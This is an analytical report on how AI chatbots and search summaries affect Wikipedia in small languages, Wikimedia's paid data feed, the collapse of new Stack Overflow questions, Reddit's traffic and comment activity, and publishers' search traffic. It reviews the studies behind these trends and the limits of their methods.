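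English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so a bad one barely affects what a model learns. In a language with little text online, Wikipedia may be the largest source developers can find. Translation software trained on it repeats its mistakes, and well-meaning outsiders use that software to write more articles. Researchers of model collapse worry about a similar loop, but here there is much less human text to dilute the errors. Learners of a threatened language may also take the errors for correct usage.

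The problem is older than generative AI. In 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots edition, mostly by altering English words. Programs had filled other editions with short template articles long before ChatGPT. AI has made it easier for people to write in a language they don't know, and harder for outsiders to notice, because the sentences now look fluent. Judah's figures come from volunteers' estimates, and nobody has tested a random sample of articles across the small editions.

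A ban on machine translation would also have drawbacks. According to Henner, the Hindi edition has 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers, and the Swahili edition has 80,000 for 100 million. Fluent editors could use translation software to add articles, if there are enough of them to correct the output.

### Wikimedia Enterprise

The Foundation cannot charge AI companies for the text of Wikipedia. Volunteers contribute under a license that lets anyone copy articles, even for profit, as long as they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. The Foundation does sell a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, which gives customers a fast, reliable feed of articles in a consistent format, with technical support and updates as editors make changes.

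Google became the first big customer in 2022, a year after the service began. On Wikipedia's 25th birthday in January 2026, the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had also signed up. Smaller customers include the search engine Ecosia and the AI company ProRata. OpenAI and Anthropic did not appear on the January list. By July, the Foundation was charging companies "like Google and Meta" and slowing access for some scrapers, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026).

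Slower free copying gives companies more reason to pay for the Foundation's feed. The Foundation also saves money when a crawler switches to the paid feed, because bots account for 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic, according to its *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. Datta lists moving more commercial bots to Enterprise among the goals for 2026–27.

Enterprise could make the Foundation less dependent on donation banners, which only visitors see. Henner says that almost all of Wikimedia's revenue comes from individual donors, and wants the Foundation to go further and sell services such as fact-checking to AI companies. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski, 2026) proposes a broader "Wikimedia and AI mission", which would include AI development by the movement itself and reuse rules that favor the commons.

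The Foundation is also trying to win readers back. According to Datta, it wants at least four companies to agree this year to feature Wikimedia content prominently and credit it properly, and it plans to count the visitors who come from sites that follow its attribution guidelines.

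## Stack Overflow

Wikipedia has lost a modest share of its readers, but the number of new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has fallen more than 99% from its peak. Users asked about 207,000 in March 2014, the busiest month. Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) puts the count for September 2026 at 969. Even in August 2008, when only invited testers could use the site, they asked 3,744.

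Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky founded Stack Overflow in 2008 as a free alternative to Experts Exchange. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a programmer's essay, says Experts Exchange charged readers 20 dollars a month for answers that other programmers had written without pay. On Stack Overflow anyone can read the answers, and those with the most votes appear first. The founders wanted each question to remain useful to someone who found it ten years later. The archive now holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, under the same kind of license as Wikipedia's articles.

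### The decline before ChatGPT

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals from the public database of Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow.

| Year | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | 156,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
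| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,100 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,800 |

Many programmers blame the early decline on strict moderation. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025), moderators became much more efficient in 2014 and closed more questions faster. A beginner's question could be closed within minutes as a duplicate of an eight-year-old thread about a somewhat different problem. In April 2018 Jay Hanlon, a Stack Overflow executive, admitted that too many people found the site "a hostile or elitist place". PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which were closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation.

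The dates fit this explanation only loosely. The busiest month was in 2014, but the yearly total peaked in 2016, and the sustained fall began in March 2018. Resentment may have taken years to build up. jpluimers (2026), in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*, also suggests some harmless causes: users had already asked many of the basic questions, few new programming languages had become popular, and some discussion had moved to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone who finds the answer in an old thread has no reason to ask again, so a good archive attracts fewer new questions over time.

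If the earlier decline had continued, it would account for between a quarter and two fifths of the drop in questions since 2022. Questions fell by about 8 percent a year from 2016 to 2022, and by about 15 percent a year from 2020 to 2022. Users would have asked about 1.05 million questions in 2025 at the slower rate and about 820,000 at the faster one, but they asked only 109,000. The faster rate probably overstates the trend, since it starts from a pandemic year, when people working at home couldn't ask colleagues in person.

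AI may not explain all of the remaining decline. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points to the 2023 moderators' strike and the policy changes that followed. The strike began in June, after the company privately told moderators to stop flagging machine-written posts, and ended in early August. A study of the dispute, summarized in *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, found that AI set off the strike but that volunteers were angry about years of decisions made without consulting them. Some of them may have left for good, but a two-month strike cannot easily explain why the yearly total halved in 2024 and fell by 73 percent in 2025.

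### How reliable the latest counts are

Articles about the site's collapse often report that it received 3,862 questions in December 2025. One of them, *Stack Overflow Hits Lowest Activity Level in Nearly Two Decades*, describes this as 78 percent fewer than a year before. The figure is plausible, but the total for a past month changes whenever someone deletes or restores a question. This is because the usual query in the Data Explorer, Stack Exchange's public tool for querying a copy of its database, counts only questions that still exist.

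In August 2026 the tool showed 3,314 questions for December 2025, according to PPC Land. In October it showed 4,166, according to Cornelißen. The figure of 3,862 probably comes from an earlier copy of the database. All three figures give a fall of between 77 and 82 percent from December 2024.

The rise between August and October is odd, because deletions can only lower a count. The total for June 2026 also rose, from 1,076 to 1,705. Moderators may have restored questions in bulk, or Stack Exchange may have changed what the database includes. September's 969 could also rise, and exact counts for recent months deserve little weight. Counts for older months have changed much less. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026) used an older copy of the data and counted 209,224 questions for March 2014, about 1 percent more than the newer counts.

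Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) gave a much lower figure, about 300 a month. No full month so far has been that low. January 2026 had 2,910 questions, so the 300 probably covered only the first few days of that month.

### Comparing Stack Overflow with sites that ChatGPT affected less

The best evidence that ChatGPT caused part of the fall comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). It compares weekly posts (questions and answers together) on Stack Overflow from January 2022 to May 2023 with those on four sites whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT.

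Two of the four sites were for programming, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so people there needed a VPN, which hides a user's location, to reach it. The other two were Mathematics Stack Exchange, for university-level questions, and MathOverflow, for research-level ones. Mathematicians could use ChatGPT, but it helped them little. At the time, the free version scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

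They used the kind of difference-in-differences regression that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan later applied to Wikipedia, but with weekly rather than monthly data. The coefficient *β*, which measures the change in posting on Stack Overflow relative to the other sites after ChatGPT's release, was −0.163. Since *e*^−0.163 is 0.85, this is an average relative decline of 15 percent over the six months. Separate estimates for each week show the gap widening as more people took up ChatGPT, to about 25 percent by the end of April 2023.

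Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. Before ChatGPT, they had been falling by about 7,000 a year, so the drop equaled almost three years of decline at the earlier rate. The paper's estimate of more than five years does not match its own figures.

The estimated 15 percent average fall in questions and answers together has a wide margin of error, from about 5 to 24 percent. For questions alone, the estimated fall was 10 percent and the margin of error includes zero, so the early evidence for that fall is weaker.

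Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25 percent a lower bound because the comparison sites may also have lost posts to ChatGPT. Some Russian and Chinese programmers did use it, and some mathematicians may have found it useful. This reasoning holds only if nothing else hurt Stack Overflow in particular during those months. The moderators' strike began just after the data end, so it did not affect the estimate. The result held when the team left out the Russian and Chinese sites, and when it allowed each site its own long-term trend.

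This comparison cannot measure the later and much larger fall. By 2024, similar models were available in Russia and China, and models had become better at mathematics, so the four sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. The remaining evidence is the timing, which no other known event fits as well. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the company's surveys rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. Questions fell by 41, 49 and 73 percent in the same years.

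Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, reached a similar estimate without relying on foreign sites. They compared the 50 most popular topics on Stack Overflow in the months around ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. Questions fell by about 15 percent, or 150 per topic each week, according to their presentation slides. To estimate the effect on visits, they used a weighted mix of other popular websites, which had closely followed Stack Overflow's traffic before the release, to predict its traffic without ChatGPT. Actual traffic was about 1 million visitors a day below that prediction, a loss of 12 percent (the slides give 15 percent). They found no detectable decline in posts on Reddit's programming forums, where users have closer social ties.

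In 2023 Stack Overflow forecast that AI would help more people learn to program, and that these newcomers would bring new questions to the site.

### Easy questions left first

Votes give little sign that Stack Overflow improved as it shrank, as it might have if ChatGPT had taken over only trivial or careless questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the share of posts with a negative score five weeks after publication stayed flat. Burtch and colleagues found that answers became more likely to receive more downvotes than upvotes. Scores are a weak measure of quality in both studies, because Stack Overflow was also losing the people who vote.

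The text of the questions changed more clearly. Burtch's team found that questions used longer words, a rough sign of complexity, and came from older accounts. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) analyzes about 6 million posts from May 2021 to May 2023. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the average question had grown from about 39 lines to 43.5, and the average answer from 20.5 to 22. The paper also uses a program trained on LeetCode, a site of graded programming exercises, to sort questions into easy, medium and hard. Medium questions became more common and easy ones rarer, while the share of hard ones showed no clear change.

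These shifts were small compared with the ordinary variation among posts. Question length, for example, rose by about 6 percent of a standard deviation. The difficulty labels may also not transfer well from LeetCode to Stack Overflow, because LeetCode exercises are self-contained puzzles and many Stack Overflow questions concern a program that fails on one particular computer.

A longer series shows a much bigger change. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 30 questions a day from late 2020 to late 2025 and had a language model rate their difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33.5 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. The code in the questions also became more complex. Topics with many earlier questions lost share to rarer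 topics, as expected if chatbots do best where they have had the most text to learn from. The questions that disappeared from the common topics were mainly basic and intermediate.

Han's team concludes that easy knowledge erodes first while more complex knowledge persists, but it persists only as a share of a much smaller total. If the team's percentages hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell 86 percent, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, and basic questions fell 99 percent, from about 36,600 to 280.

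Programmers say they still want other people's help with some questions. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*. Participants preferred AI for convenience but turned to communities when a question was complex or ambiguous, or when they needed an answer they could trust. The team recruited many participants on those communities, so people who had stopped using them were probably underrepresented.

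The two 2024 studies differ on who left. Burtch's team found that newer accounts withdrew most. In del Rio-Chanona's data, posting fell by only 8 percent among first-time posters relative to the comparison sites, by about 22 percent among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and by 15 percent among those with more than 100. The findings conflict partly because Burtch's concerns people who ask questions, while del Rio-Chanona's also covers answers, which experienced users write more of. Experienced users also cut their answers more than their questions. Del Rio-Chanona's team suggests that writing an answer earns less recognition when fewer people are there to see it.

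Experts were leaving a smaller sister site before ChatGPT's release. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of a Stack Exchange site for programmers who work with the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Users with a reputation score of at least 10,000 wrote 53.5 percent of the accepted answers in 2020 but 10.9 percent in 2022. After the release, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer grew from about 3 hours to 13. Slower answers give people another reason to ask a chatbot.

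### Did people who asked start to answer?

AI could also add to the commons by helping people who used to ask questions start answering them. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, looked for this shift among the 926,739 people who posted on Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT. They called someone with at least ten posts a consumer if 80 percent or more were questions, and a producer if 80 percent or more were answers. Consumers made up 1.2 percent of users and producers 2.2 percent, while about 95 percent had posted too little to classify.

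After ChatGPT appeared, consumers asked fewer questions, and their average number of weekly answers rose by about 0.18, from 1.1. Producers' average fell by about 0.22, from 3.8. Consumers' answers also became more similar to ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Askers accepted a smaller share of consumers' answers (down 2 percentage points) and a larger share of producers' (up 2.3 points). The team suggests that AI let people who had lacked the knowledge or confidence contribute, but did not earn them the same standing as established experts.

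The number of consumers who answered questions fell by more than half after ChatGPT's release, from 7,308 to 3,413. Of those who had answered at least once before the release, 4,506 stopped and 2,802 continued, while only 611 began answering for the first time. Those who continued wrote about as many answers each as before, and the group's average rose partly because people who seldom answered had stopped.

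The way the study sorted people may also have produced some of the pattern. Someone who asked unusually many questions one year would probably return to a more even mix the next, with or without ChatGPT, and someone who answered unusually often would probably slow down. Both changes are in the direction Kim's team found. Repeating the analysis on two years before ChatGPT would show how much of the result comes from this effect. The study gives little reason to think that former askers are replacing the answerers who left.

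### What a private answer leaves behind

A programmer who asks a chatbot usually gets help in seconds, without the risk of having the question closed as a duplicate. For that person, the chatbot is often better. Later readers lose out because they cannot see the exchange. On Stack Overflow, some of them would also have corrected the answer or added that it fails on a newer version of the software.

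The public loses little when people stop posting questions that a chatbot can answer correctly because the web already contains the answer many times over. Many basic questions are of this kind, though Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates made up only 3 percent of posts. The loss is more serious for advanced questions and for problems with new software that nobody has yet described in public. PPC Land notes that the newest entries in the archive increasingly describe an older generation of tools.

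Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community replied in October 2026 that people who predict the site's death are confusing its disappearance with "a change in how people access knowledge", according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). This fairly describes the archive, which is still online and which AI models have learned from, but it does not address the concern about problems that nobody has written up yet.

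A stronger reply is that other records fill the gap. Programmers still write documentation, publish code and leave notes for colleagues, and AI companies log what people ask. These records differ in content and in who can use them.

| Record | Who can use it | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | Anyone, including rival AI developers | Problems its writers did not foresee |
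| Public code and discussions on GitHub | Anyone, including rival AI developers | The failed attempts and the reason a fix worked |
| Company wikis and private code | Employees of that company | Corrections from outsiders |
| Chat logs | The user and the AI company | A check by other people |

Documentation is the best substitute for Stack Overflow on simple questions. It explains how a tool should work, and Google now gives AI assistants direct access to about 40 million such documents, updated within a day. But a manual's author does not know which mistakes thousands of users will make or which other programs will conflict with the tool, and Stack Overflow was largely a record of those conflicts.

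AI models can learn programming from public code as well as from Stack Overflow. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data, posting tended to fall more for programming languages with more projects on GitHub (a correlation of −0.45). One likely reason is that ChatGPT had seen more examples of these languages and could answer better. Coding assistants can also run a program, read the error message and try again, so they can solve some problems that nobody has written about. If the programmer publishes the corrected code, other people and models can learn from it, but they may not learn why the earlier version failed, and much commercial code never becomes public.

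Chat logs are the closest replacement for the lost questions, because they show what people struggle with and sometimes whether a suggestion worked. But only the company that runs the chatbot can learn from them at scale. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues see this as a threat to competition. A popular chatbot reduces the public text that rivals could train on, while its owner collects the private text that replaces it. This advantage grows with the number of users, so new competitors start further behind each year.

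Developers of open models had relied on the public version. Han and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA models were trained on Stack Exchange data, which is also in The Pile, a public collection of training text. Anyone can still download the archive, though Stack Exchange no longer posts official copies on the Internet Archive. Volunteers have uploaded an unofficial copy there, the Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), which runs to the end of 2025. Stack Overflow also sells AI companies access to its data, but because it gets about 1,000 new questions a month, buyers are paying mainly for older posts.

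Some of the people Pang and colleagues interviewed proposed that an AI assistant help its user in private, then offer to publish the solution to a community site once people had checked it. This would put some of the new problems now solved in private chats on the open web, without making anyone wait 13 hours for help. It would still need volunteers to check the solutions, and Stack Overflow has been losing volunteers as well.

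## Reddit

Reddit grew while activity on Stack Overflow collapsed, although volunteers write the text on both sites. Reddit's discussion communities, called subreddits, cover subjects from cooking to personal finance, and unpaid moderators set and enforce each one's rules. Burtch and colleagues found no detectable decline in Reddit's programming communities after ChatGPT's release. Daily users across the site then rose from about 73 million at the end of 2023 to 130 million in mid-2026, where the number stalled.

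| Quarter | Daily users | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 101.7 million | 39% |
| July–September 2025 | 116 million | about 20% |
| October–December 2025 | 121.4 million | 19% |
| April–June 2026 | 130.3 million | 18% |
| July–September 2026 | 130.3 million | 12% |

These are Reddit's own counts, from its annual report for 2025, an earnings call (Reddit, 2025), Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit Blames Google Algorithm Change For Weaker Than Expected Growth*, EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* and Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026). In its October 2026 letter to shareholders, quoted by Rijo, Reddit warned that visits from search had fallen "meaningfully" and that daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage before the end of the year. A 12 percent drop would leave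 about 115 million daily users, fewer than a year earlier.

Reddit's income has not followed the size of its audience. Advertising revenue rose 54 percent in the same quarter, to $847 million, because logged-in users bring in more than 80 percent of what Reddit earns from its audience. Visitors from search are mostly logged out, and people without an account cannot post or comment, so the number of visitors is a poor guide to whether people still write on Reddit.

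### Comments in communities that Overviews can cite

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, counted comments instead. They compared Reddit's adult communities with its general ones. Both can appear in Google's ordinary results, but only the general communities can appear in AI Overviews, because Google bars Overviews from citing sexually explicit content. If Overviews affect how much people write on Reddit, activity in the two groups should diverge once the feature spreads.

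One study used Arctic Shift, a public archive of Reddit, to follow 70,683 general and 34,329 adult communities daily from January 2024 to July 2025. Each community had at least ten posts in December 2023. The study dated the change to August 15, 2024, when Google first extended AI Overviews beyond the United States.

| Daily average per community | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, general communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
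| Comments, adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |
| People commenting, general communities | 53.6 | 60.0 | +6.4 |
| People commenting, adult communities | 13.0 | 12.7 | −0.3 |

The estimated effect on comments is the difference between the two changes, 12.6 a day, or 12.0 percent of the general communities' earlier average. The estimated effect on the number of people commenting is 6.7 a day, or 12.4 percent. Since the two rose by about the same percentage, the gain came from more people joining in, not from regulars writing more. Small communities gained the most proportionally, with comments rising 56 percent in those with 239 to 2,080 subscribers, compared with 10 percent in the largest quarter. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of new posts, so Overviews may have brought more replies but not more discussions.

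More than a quarter of the estimated gain in comments comes from a decline in the adult communities. That part is a real gain only if the general communities would otherwise have lost just as many comments. The method compares numbers of comments, as the first draft of the Wikipedia study did with page views, but here comparing percentages would make the effect larger, about 22 percent. The estimate for the number of people commenting is more reliable, because hardly any of it comes from the adult communities.

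The adult communities may still be a poor comparison. About 98 percent of the people who write in them do not write in general communities, so the two groups' habits could change for different reasons. Reddit was also growing very fast in late 2024. If the newcomers preferred general topics to adult material, general communities would have grown faster than adult ones even without Overviews.

Zhang and colleagues checked for such a gap after three earlier events that might have favored general communities: Reddit's data agreement with Google, a Google ranking update and Reddit's stock-market listing. They found none. But all three events fell within a month, in February and March 2024, and each check covered only the 30 days afterward, so the checks could have missed a slow effect. The result for comments also holds up under less drift between the groups than the Wikipedia results did. It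 holds for drift of up to 30 percent of the largest earlier shift, and the result for the number of people commenting holds for up to 50 percent.

### Why Reddit might gain where Wikipedia lost

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to what people want from Reddit. A summary can answer a factual question, but someone who asks what it is like to live in Paris may want to read the whole discussion, and an Overview points them to it. To test this, they had a language model sort communities by whether a reader could get most of the value from the posts alone. Communities built on opinions and experiences gained 17.6 comments a day, and fact-based ones gained 7.7. Because these are absolute counts, the gap would be smaller in proportion if the opinion communities were busier to begin with.

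Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, who found the loss on Wikipedia, offer another explanation. Reddit rarely ranks near the top of Google's ordinary results, but since its data agreement with Google, it has been one of the most cited sources in AI Overviews.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, an Overview cut clicks on ordinary links from 61 to about 35 per 100 searches and added 3 clicks on its own links. A site that gets 1 percent of the ordinary clicks would lose 0.26 visits per 100 searches, and would need almost 9 percent of the Overview clicks to win them back. A share about nine times as large is conceivable for a site that Google cites often and ranks low. It is much harder to reach for Wikipedia, which Overviews also cite often but which already ranks near the top.

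The citation explanation is possible given the arithmetic, but the agreement may not have caused the citations. Google may cite Reddit often because people like its answers. Zhang's comparison cannot separate that from the effect of the agreement, because every general community came under the agreement at the same time. The study also counts comments, not visits, so Reddit could have lost thousands of passing readers and gained a few who opened an account and stayed.

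### The gain fades

The gain faded after Google launched AI Mode worldwide on August 21, 2025. Zhang and colleagues extended their data to December and found that the estimated gain fell from 17.2 comments a day to 4.6 for opinion communities, and from 7.7 to 4.8 for fact-based ones. By November, the gap between general and adult communities was no longer distinguishable from its level before Overviews.

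They attribute this to AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions that they would once have taken to Reddit. The gain had held steady from April to July 2025, which fits a sudden cause better than a gradual rise in trust in AI answers. Another possible cause emerged within weeks, when ChatGPT's citations of Reddit dropped suddenly after September 11, according to charts shared on social media and described in Stocktwits' *Is Reddit's AI Partnerships-Fueled Momentum Waning?* That drop is a weaker explanation, since Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had told investors that chatbots were "not a traffic driver today", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit*. Wang's experiment, in which AI Mode reduced clicks to Reddit, supports Zhang's account.

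Huffman also blames Google's AI features for the fall in search visits in 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*). *Reddit Continues To Decline* (Schwartz, 2026) points to Google's ranking instead. Reddit now appears in the results for fewer searches, and the search consultant Glenn Gabe found further losses in Germany, Italy and Spain after Google's November 2026 update. Gabe thinks the updates hit pages that Reddit had translated with AI. An AI Overview can take clicks from a page but doesn't remove it from the ranking, so part of the fall probably has nothing to do with AI answers.

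Reddit's growth is weak evidence that AI leaves discussion sites unharmed, because Google's ranking was raising its traffic. Google gave Reddit special placement in its results for years, according to Schwartz, and its March 2024 update greatly increased the site's search traffic. The growth is also harder to interpret because most of it in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to The Desk (2025), and some of the text that foreign visitors found was machine-translated.

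### Machine-written posts

Zhang's comment counts include any that machines wrote, so bots could make a community look more active than it is. The share of machine-written posts on Reddit appears too small for that. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found sharp increases in such posts on Medium, Quora and Reddit after ChatGPT's release, with Reddit's by far the smallest. The detector flagged about 1.3 percent of Reddit posts in January 2022 and 2.5 percent in October 2024, when it flagged more than 35 percent on each of the other two sites. The 2022 figure must consist almost entirely of mistakes, since ChatGPT did not yet exist. The detector may also miss many short or edited texts. Even so, bots are an unlikely explanation for a gain that faded in late 2025, when people had strong reasons to post more machine-written text.

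Moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) suspected that they caught only some AI-generated posts, and most opposed such posts. A moderator of r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, worried that AI "does make trolling easier". Some people use AI because they want to contribute a decent answer in a respected community, such as r/AskHistorians, and cannot write one themselves. Three moderators saw a benefit for people who are not fluent in English, though one of them, from r/changemyview, added that a post should still be "sufficiently their words". Another moderator imagined Reddit itself using AI posts to revive quiet communities.

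Advertisers have another motive. If AI systems often quote Reddit, a fake customer's praise for a product may end up in an AI answer, where readers don't see the account's history or the skeptical replies. The marketer who described planting product lists for AI systems to cite could do the same with a few Reddit accounts. Such posts are hard to count because their writers disguise them as ordinary ones. They also threaten Reddit's value as a source of people's real experiences.

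Some Reddit communities have adopted their own rules about AI. For *AI Rules?* (2024), Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits. The number with a rule about AI more than doubled within a year, though such rules remained uncommon. They were more common in large subreddits and those about art or celebrities, and less common in support groups. Many concerned images rather than text, and moderators usually justified them by quality and authenticity. Such rules might matter more in support groups, because people in distress have more reason to care whether a human is replying. Social media companies have done less that is specific to AI. Of the 40 platforms Gao's team examined, about a third did not explicitly address AI-generated content, and most of the others mainly applied their existing rules to it or asked for disclosure.

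### Who gets paid

Reddit users own what they post, but the site's terms give the company a broad license to use the posts and let others use them. Reddit can therefore sell permission to use them, unlike Wikipedia, whose text anyone may copy. Reddit reached such agreements with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI that May. The users who wrote the posts and the moderators who kept them readable receive none of the money.

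Reddit earns much less from licensing its data than from advertising. Google pays it about 60 million dollars a year, or 15 million a quarter, according to press reports. In the third quarter of 2026, Reddit's revenue from everything except advertising, including the data licenses, was 48 million dollars, about 5 percent of the total. Logged-out visitors, many of whom come from Google, bring in less than 20 percent of advertising revenue, or at most 169 million dollars a quarter. If Google's AI answers reduced that maximum by 9 percent, the loss would about equal Google's quarterly payment.

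In July 2026 Reddit was debating whether to renew its deal with Google, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026), and Schwartz still treated the renewal as uncertain at the end of November. Agarwal and Sen suggest a possible reason for Reddit's hesitation besides price, which is that a license can leave a site dependent on Google without giving it readers of its own.

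Reddit has also sued companies that it accuses of taking posts without a license. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that the company's crawlers kept visiting the site after Anthropic had said it was blocking them. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-collection firms in federal court in New York. It alleged that the firms had bypassed Google's protections to collect Reddit posts from Google's results pages, and that Perplexity used the data. Because Reddit doesn't own the posts, the first suit relies largely on its terms of use and the second on a law against evading technical barriers. If such claims succeed, a platform can control who copies its users' writing without holding the copyright or consulting the users.

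Shareholders, by contrast, accused Reddit in a federal suit filed in California in June 2025 of playing down how much search traffic it was losing to Google's AI answers. The disputed statements date from October 2024 to May 2025, a period in which Zhang and colleagues find comments rising. Both could be true, since investors were concerned about visits and Zhang and colleagues measured participation.

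Reddit's latest response would harm the open web more than any fall in traffic so far. In October 2026 Huffman told shareholders that the company would increasingly push people to log in. Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026) described this as the end of decades of free browsing "for people and bots". Southern describes a test of a login-only version. The change makes commercial sense because logged-in users spend more time on the site each year, from 5 minutes a day in their first year to 40 in their fifth, according to figures from Reddit's chief operating officer reproduced by Schwartz. It also fits Peyronnet's model, in which the sites with the most valuable material close first. But a person searching for others with the same rare illness would then need an account to read their posts, and outside archives such as the one Zhang's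 team used would be harder to maintain.

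## News sites and small publishers

Many news sites and independent blogs lack the logged-in users who helped Reddit when its visits from Google fell. Their search traffic fell steeply in 2025, and some closed or cut staff. It is less certain how much of this was caused by AI, and the answer probably differs between a national newspaper and a travel blog.

### Visits from Google

The best record comes from Chartbeat, whose software counts readers on thousands of publishers' sites. It supplied totals for 2,576 of them to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), a yearly report from a journalism research center in Oxford. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) adds a comparison with May 2023.

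| Visits to publishers' sites from | Year to November 2025 | May 2023 to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search, worldwide | −33% | −21% |
| Google Search, United States | −38% | −22% |
| Google Discover (a feed of suggested articles), worldwide | −21% | −18% |
| Facebook, worldwide | +9% | −43% |
| X, worldwide | +15% | −46% |

The loss over 30 months is smaller than the loss over the last 12, so search traffic must have risen before it fell. For every 100 visits Google Search sent these sites in May 2023, it sent about 118 in November 2024 and 79 in November 2025. The American presidential election probably accounts for part of the 2024 peak, but it can't account for all of it, because Chartbeat also measured a 34 percent fall between December 2024 and December 2025.

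Publishers therefore got more visits from Google two years after ChatGPT's release than six months after it, and the steep fall came in 2025, while AI Overviews were spreading. The timing is consistent with Overviews causing the fall, but the Reuters Institute calls their share of it "not clear". Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that Overviews reduce sites' clicks from Google by about 16 percent, half the drop Chartbeat's publishers saw that year. Google has also kept Overviews off most searches for hard news. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the click rate on unpaid results fell 41 percent in a year even on searches without an Overview, for reasons nobody has explained.

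Over two years, visits from all search engines combined fell 60 percent at publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47 percent at those with up to 100,000, and 22 percent at larger ones, according to Chartbeat data in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Axios doesn't say whether Chartbeat sorted the sites by their size at the start or the end of the period. If it used the end, a mid-sized site that lost most of its readers would count as a small one with a huge loss, making the gap between the groups look too wide. Closures would make the gap look too narrow, since a site that shuts down drops out of the data.

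Total readership fell much less than search traffic. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's clients fell 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, a drop that Axios considers normal for a year without a big election. Lost search traffic could also explain it. A site that got 18 percent of its page views from Google Search would lose 6 percent of the total if those views fell by a third and nothing else changed. Direct visits, email and apps made up for some of the lost search traffic, and chatbots for almost none of it. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but Google Search still sent publishers 500 times as many.

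The Axios column *The digital world disruption* (July 2026) described a "total collapse of Google Search traffic", but the Chartbeat figure it cited was a 34 percent fall over a year.

### Two studies from industry associations

*Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study of eight large publishing groups with 147 sites between them. Britain's Association of Online Publishers, which Reeves heads, commissioned the study. Visits from Google Search fell 7.1 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025. The forecast in the title assumes ten consecutive quarterly falls of that size, which would reduce every 100 visits to 48 by the third quarter of 2027.

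A single change between two quarters is a poor basis for that forecast, because readership varies with the seasons. Search visits rose 22 percent for travel pages and 37 percent for sports pages, and summer holidays and the sporting calendar are more likely causes than anything Google did. A comparison with the spring of 2024 would have removed the seasonal effect.

How-to guides lost more than 20 percent of their Google visits, and those about food and drink lost 54 percent. News reports, which drew more visits than all other kinds of page combined, lost 4 percent, while opinion pieces gained 4 percent. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if AI answers caused the losses, because a summary can replace a recipe more easily than an opinion column. Product reviews fit the pattern less well, as they lost only 1 percent.

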